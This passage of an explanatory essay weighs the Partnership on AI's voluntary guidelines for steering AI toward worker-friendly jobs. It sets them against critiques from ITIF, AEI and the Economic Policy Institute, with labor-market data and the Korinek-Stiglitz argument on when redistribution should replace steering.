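The $1 million figure would cover every leading AI model today. But firms set their own thresholds, so a reluctant firm could choose one that its products never reach.

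To earn the signal for involving workers in development, a firm must give them enough authority to end a project if it would do unacceptable harm that nobody can remove or reduce. The matching practice is weaker, because it only has firms take workers "seriously" when they say a project needs to end, and managers could still continue it. Firms should also pay the outside workers and experts they consult, and protect people who speak up from retaliation.

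The guidelines ask AI creators to build systems that complement workers, especially low-paid ones. Under the Partnership's definition, a system complements a group of workers if demand for their labor rises when the system gets cheaper, and substitutes for them if demand falls. A chatbot sold as an assistant for call center agents is therefore a substitute if call centers hire fewer agents as chatbots get cheaper. Applying the definition means predicting labor demand, a difficult task that Klinova and Korinek's seven questions were meant to help with.

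Only AI users have to commit to staying neutral when workers organize or form a union. The Partnership reasons that employers have so much authority that workers may need to act together to have any say over AI.

Users also have most of the responsibility for sharing productivity gains, because they set wages, hours and staffing. Creators should avoid designs that make sharing unlikely, such as systems that remove so much skill from a job that employers see workers as interchangeable. They should also ask customers to follow the guidelines, preferably as a condition of sale, and users should prefer vendors that follow them.

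Governments can build the assessment into AI standards, or carry it out themselves before giving an industry tax breaks to move into a region. Unions can use it to audit a system an employer wants to buy, and can base clauses in collective agreements on the practices.

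## Can firms steer AI toward better jobs, and what do critics say?

The Partnership on AI published 13 endorsements with its guidelines, and 12 came from members of the 23-person steering committee that oversaw the work. The committee included staff of Microsoft, IBM, Intel, OpenAI and DeepMind, the economists Korinek and Daron Acemoglu, an adviser to the American union federation AFL-CIO, and the head of India's Self Employed Women's Association. The only endorsement from an organization came from United for Respect, an American workers' group whose co-founder sat on the committee.

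The endorsements are therefore weak evidence of wider support. The Partnership on AI also warns readers not to take the document as the view of any committee member or partner organization. Endorsers from OpenAI and Intel offered to help refine or test the guidelines, and United for Respect hoped to use them to evaluate employers. None of the 13 statements commits a company to assessing a particular product.

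In the published document, Andrew Kortina, a co-founder of the payment company Venmo, says he expects companies to cut staff because that is the easiest way to profit from greater efficiency. He hopes policymakers will consider redistributing some of the profits. He is blunter on the Partnership on AI's *Endorsements* web page, where he asks when corporations last chose the right thing over the most profitable one and says he has been reading about how they were forced to accept safety and fairness rules.

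### Profit and competition

Robert Seamans raised the same problem at the 2021 GovAI seminar, though he was more hopeful. He and his coauthors had surveyed AI start-ups, and about 60 percent said they had ethical principles, more than he expected. Start-ups that worked closely with a large technology company were more likely to have them, so he suggested persuading the large companies first. However, adopting principles costs a company much less than giving up a profitable product.

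Competition makes it harder for firms to forgo technology that replaces workers. In Korinek's burger robot example, the chains without the robot lose sales and 16,500 jobs. A chain that rejected the robot to protect its staff could still lose many of those jobs if a competitor bought it.

Korinek and Stiglitz's baseline model suggests that voluntary action is most realistic when the design that is better for workers is almost as profitable as the alternative. Profit, like output, barely changes near its peak, so a firm gives up little by choosing that design. A call center, for example, might let agents ignore its software's advice at very little cost. But a checklist is unlikely to persuade many firms to keep their agents when a chatbot could do the work for a tenth of the price.

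Customers and governments could make worker-friendly AI more profitable. Seamans compared it to free-range eggs, which some customers pay extra for. Stephanie Bell replied that the evidence on whether people will pay more to help workers is mixed. Seamans also asked whether governments could buy only from firms that had adopted the Partnership's framework. Klinova liked the idea because officials who want technology that helps workers otherwise have little information besides vendors' marketing.

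Korinek, too, wants government policy to supplement goodwill. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, he recommends lower taxes on labor, possibly with targeted taxes on technology that only replaces workers. He also wants governments to consider labor market effects when they fund research, and to give workers' representatives a say in companies' decisions.

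Bell defended the voluntary approach because she thought it would be easier to convince some companies to accept slightly lower profits than to get governments to redistribute income on a large scale, especially across borders. She may be right, but a slight loss of profit at some companies would do far less for workers than large transfers, so her comparison supports voluntary steering as a start but not as a substitute for redistribution.

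### Predicting the effects

A firm that wants to help workers still has to know which products will do so. Seamans argued that people can tell whether a technology displaces or augments labor only after the fact. He therefore opposed taxing technologies based on forecasts, and Klinova agreed that such a tax would be "scary." Seamans still preferred the Partnership's approach over government rules. A firm that misjudges its own product can correct the mistake more easily than a legislature can rewrite a tax.

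The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, makes a similar argument with examples from history. According to AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), cash machines were expected to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Satellite navigation replaced map-reading and later made ride-hailing and delivery apps possible.

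Of these two examples, satellite navigation is the stronger objection to assessment. Klinova and Korinek ask whether lower costs will increase sales and create jobs, as happened at the banks. An assessor in the 1970s could have considered that possibility without knowing how many branches would open. But nobody assessing satellite navigation before smartphones could have been expected to list ride-hailing drivers among the people affected.

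General-purpose AI models are more like satellite navigation than cash machines. The Partnership on AI intends its guidelines for every kind of AI system, but it recommends Korinek's method for estimating job and wage effects especially when a system's future uses are fairly certain. Under the illustrative $1 million threshold, even remote possibilities count, so the developer of a leading model that can write code, answer customers and evaluate employees would have to disclose almost every risk signal on the list, and readers would learn very little from the disclosure.

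The employer that deploys the model knows more, but its plans can change. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks and checks the results by computer vision. They suspect that it is technically similar to the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, although it is meant to build workers' independence and Amazon's app is apparently meant to control them. They admit that they can't predict whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion for control as well.

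The guidelines partly address this by recommending that both developers and employers repeat their assessments. Repeated assessments can catch a harmful change after it happens, but they don't help a developer decide beforehand whether to release a general-purpose model.

### Is displacement good for workers?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects to the goal itself. Its *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* criticizes the 2026 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues for the Brookings Institution. That paper defines technology as "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. ITIF says tractors would have been suspect by this test, and argues that living standards have risen largely because people found ways to do old tasks with less labor. If fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, the others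 can do different work and the economy produces more.

Acemoglu and his coauthors accept much of this. They write that automation is not immoral or inherently undesirable, and that a technology that doesn't meet their definition may still benefit society. ITIF is wrong to treat their paper as a demand that nobody ever lose a job. But the two sides disagree about how well displaced workers recover.

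ITIF cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years. About 66 percent of them had found work again, as had 74.5 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those in new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before.

These numbers are less reassuring than ITIF suggests. The earnings comparison leaves out everyone who had no job or only a part-time one. Even if all the re-employed worked full-time, more than three quarters of them would have to match their old pay for half of all displaced workers to do so. However, some of the people without jobs may have retired by choice, and the figures cover all layoffs, not only those caused by technology.

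Historical evidence partly supports each side. Seamans cited research by David Autor and Anna Salomons, which found that past productivity gains reduced employment in the industries where they occurred but increased it by more elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the gains can take a long time to reach workers. British weavers' earnings fell by two thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. Wages eventually recovered as railways, new factories and offices created new kinds of skilled work.

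The new work may also go to different people. More than six in ten Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980, automation mostly displaced production and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required more education. So a rise in average living standards doesn't show that the displaced workers benefited.

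ITIF is more persuasive about bad jobs. It cites surveys that found low job satisfaction among cashiers, hand packers, telemarketers and others, and a study of taxi drivers in Cameroon in which 73 percent had suffered lower back pain in the past year. A measure based only on labor demand counts the loss of such jobs as a harm even if workers would gladly leave them for something better. Whether workers benefit from losing these jobs depends on whether something better is available. ITIF would rely on training and help finding new jobs. At the GovAI seminar, Klinova also supported training but warned that it becomes "a losing battle" if the number of good jobs keeps falling.

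### Opening skilled work to more people

Making expertise less scarce can be good for workers who never had it. AEI reports that the economist Joshua Gans uses schooling to make this point against the definition of pro-worker technology. Universal education gave millions of people valuable skills, but it also reduced the extra pay that the educated few had earned. To Gans, a definition that implies schooling has mixed effects on workers seems unstable.

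Acemoglu and colleagues themselves describe a similar case. Ride-hailing apps opened driving for hire to almost anyone with a car and a smartphone, because drivers no longer had to know a city's streets or hold a taxi license in cities that restricted them.

| US taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Number employed | 289,000 | 780,000 |
| Average earnings, as a share of the economy-wide average | 67% | 55% |

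Multiplying the two rows shows that drivers' total earnings, measured in average American incomes, more than doubled. Existing drivers faced much more competition, while millions of people chose the new work over their other options. Acemoglu and his coauthors credit the apps with creating opportunities but don't classify them as pro-worker, because they made drivers' expertise less valuable.

This criticism applies less to Klinova and Korinek's method. They look at demand for each group of workers, and the steering model gives more weight to people with lower incomes, so a technology that opens better work to the low-paid can pass even if it reduces experts' pay. The guidelines also count wider access to the labor market as an opportunity. But in the taxi case the existing drivers were not well paid either, so the weighting alone doesn't settle whether the apps were good for workers. Under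 the guidelines, firms would still have to plan for the drivers who lost out.

AEI, following Gans, also asks what market failure steering is supposed to fix. Acemoglu and colleagues name several candidates, including the incentives of leading firms and an ideology among computer scientists whose highest goal is machines that surpass all human abilities. Korinek and Stiglitz's baseline case rests on distribution and doesn't require a market failure.

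### Employers' power

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on low- and middle-income workers, thinks the debate about AI distracts people from the main cause of poor pay. It blames weaker unions, a neglected minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment. When employers have more bargaining power than workers, they can use new technology to take more of what a firm produces. The same technology could raise wages if power were better balanced.

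Much of its evidence concerns timing. In the late 1990s, the internet spread and productivity growth accelerated, but low unemployment brought healthy wage growth to most workers. American college graduates earned about 35 percent more than comparable non-graduates in 1979 and 63 percent more in 2000. By 2023 the gap had grown to only 67 percent, even though computers kept spreading through workplaces.

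The institute also compares countries that had access to similar technology. Between 2000 and 2022, the employment rate of Americans with a high school education but no college degree fell from 77 to 71 percent. In Germany, the rate for people with equivalent schooling rose from 70 to 83 percent. This is good evidence that institutions can outweigh technology. The design of technology may still matter, since both countries might have done better with different machines.

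Tracking devices in trucks illustrate the institute's view. Companies use them to pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. Drivers with more bargaining power could use the devices' records to prove they had waited for hours at a port and demand pay for that time.

In another example, hiring software in the mid-2010s often rejected applicants who had been unemployed for more than six months. Banning that filter would have helped some of them, but because there were too few jobs, other unemployed applicants would have lost out. The institute argues that higher public and private spending would have solved the underlying shortage of jobs. Similarly, a firm using a checklist could remove a risk signal from its hiring system without increasing the demand for labor.

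The guidelines do address power by recommending that employers stay neutral when workers organize, and the institute itself supports AI provisions in collective agreements. Bell told the 2021 seminar that unions could not be the only route because membership was at a historic low worldwide. Technology can also change the balance of power, as when firms choose machines that make workers easier to replace. So the choice between strengthening workers and redirecting technology is partly a false one, although the institute has a good case for putting worker power ahead of AI-specific rules. The institute accepts that AI could still be an exception to the historical pattern it describes.

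### Whether anyone can choose the direction

All of this assumes that the direction of technology can change. Korinek calls the view that it can't "technological fatalism." A fatalist can point to competition between countries as well as firms. ITIF predicts that a country that suppresses labor-displacing technology will lose investment, production and jobs to countries that don't.

Klinova gave an example that supports part of this view. After companies developed self-order kiosks for fast-food restaurants in the United States, installing them elsewhere cost so little that even low-paid workers could not compete. She showed a kiosk in South Africa, where unemployment was already 29 percent before the pandemic. People in another country had effectively chosen the direction of technological change for South African workers.

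In the Institute for New Economic Thinking article, Korinek replies that tax rules, research funding and companies' decisions already influence which technologies people develop. The historical record is also evidence against a single fixed path for technology. Acemoglu and colleagues note that labor's share of American income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite continuing automation, and has fallen since. They attribute the earlier rise mainly to the creation of new skilled tasks.

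That shows the balance between automation and new work can vary, but not that anybody can control it. Governments have the most obvious means of influence, through taxes and research budgets, and large developers have some through the products they choose to build. A small employer buying finished software has much less. It mainly chooses how to use the software and what to do with the savings.

### When redistribution should take over

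Korinek and Stiglitz themselves see a limit to steering. As labor loses value, the benefits of steering decline beyond a certain threshold because two effects oppose each other.

When wages fall, workers need larger transfers, and each additional dollar costs more to deliver because higher taxes do more damage to the economy. A technology that raises wages reduces the need for those transfers, so it saves more as wages fall. But as labor becomes less important to production, there is less wage income for any technology to raise, and eventually this outweighs the greater savings.

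Suppose that steering raises a worker's wage by 10 percent, and that the cost of delivering an extra dollar through transfers rises as wages fall:

| Wage without steering | Extra pay from steering | Cost of transferring one more dollar | Transfer costs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $0.20 | $2 |
| $50 | $5 | $0.60 | $3 |
| $10 | $1 | $1.00 | $1 |

Steering saves the most in the middle row. In the last row, a 10 percent raise cannot replace the lost $90, so redistribution has to make up most of the loss even though transfers are expensive.

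Past the threshold, Korinek and Stiglitz would direct innovation increasingly toward human well-being instead of labor productivity. Korinek sees steering before that point as a way to buy time for building new institutions. He suggests public ownership stakes in AI companies, or a universal income that starts small and grows automatically with income from sources other than labor.

Klinova made a similar case in 2021, when Korinek asked her about a future without jobs. She said that if good jobs disappeared too quickly, the resulting discontent could stop technological progress. She also noted that even the boldest basic income proposals offered only about $10,000 to $13,000 a year.

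Steering AI toward better jobs is most attractive when governments are bad at redistributing income, but it works only while labor still has considerable value. If governments are still bad at redistribution when AI can do most work more cheaply than people, developers will not be able to make up for it by designing better jobs.
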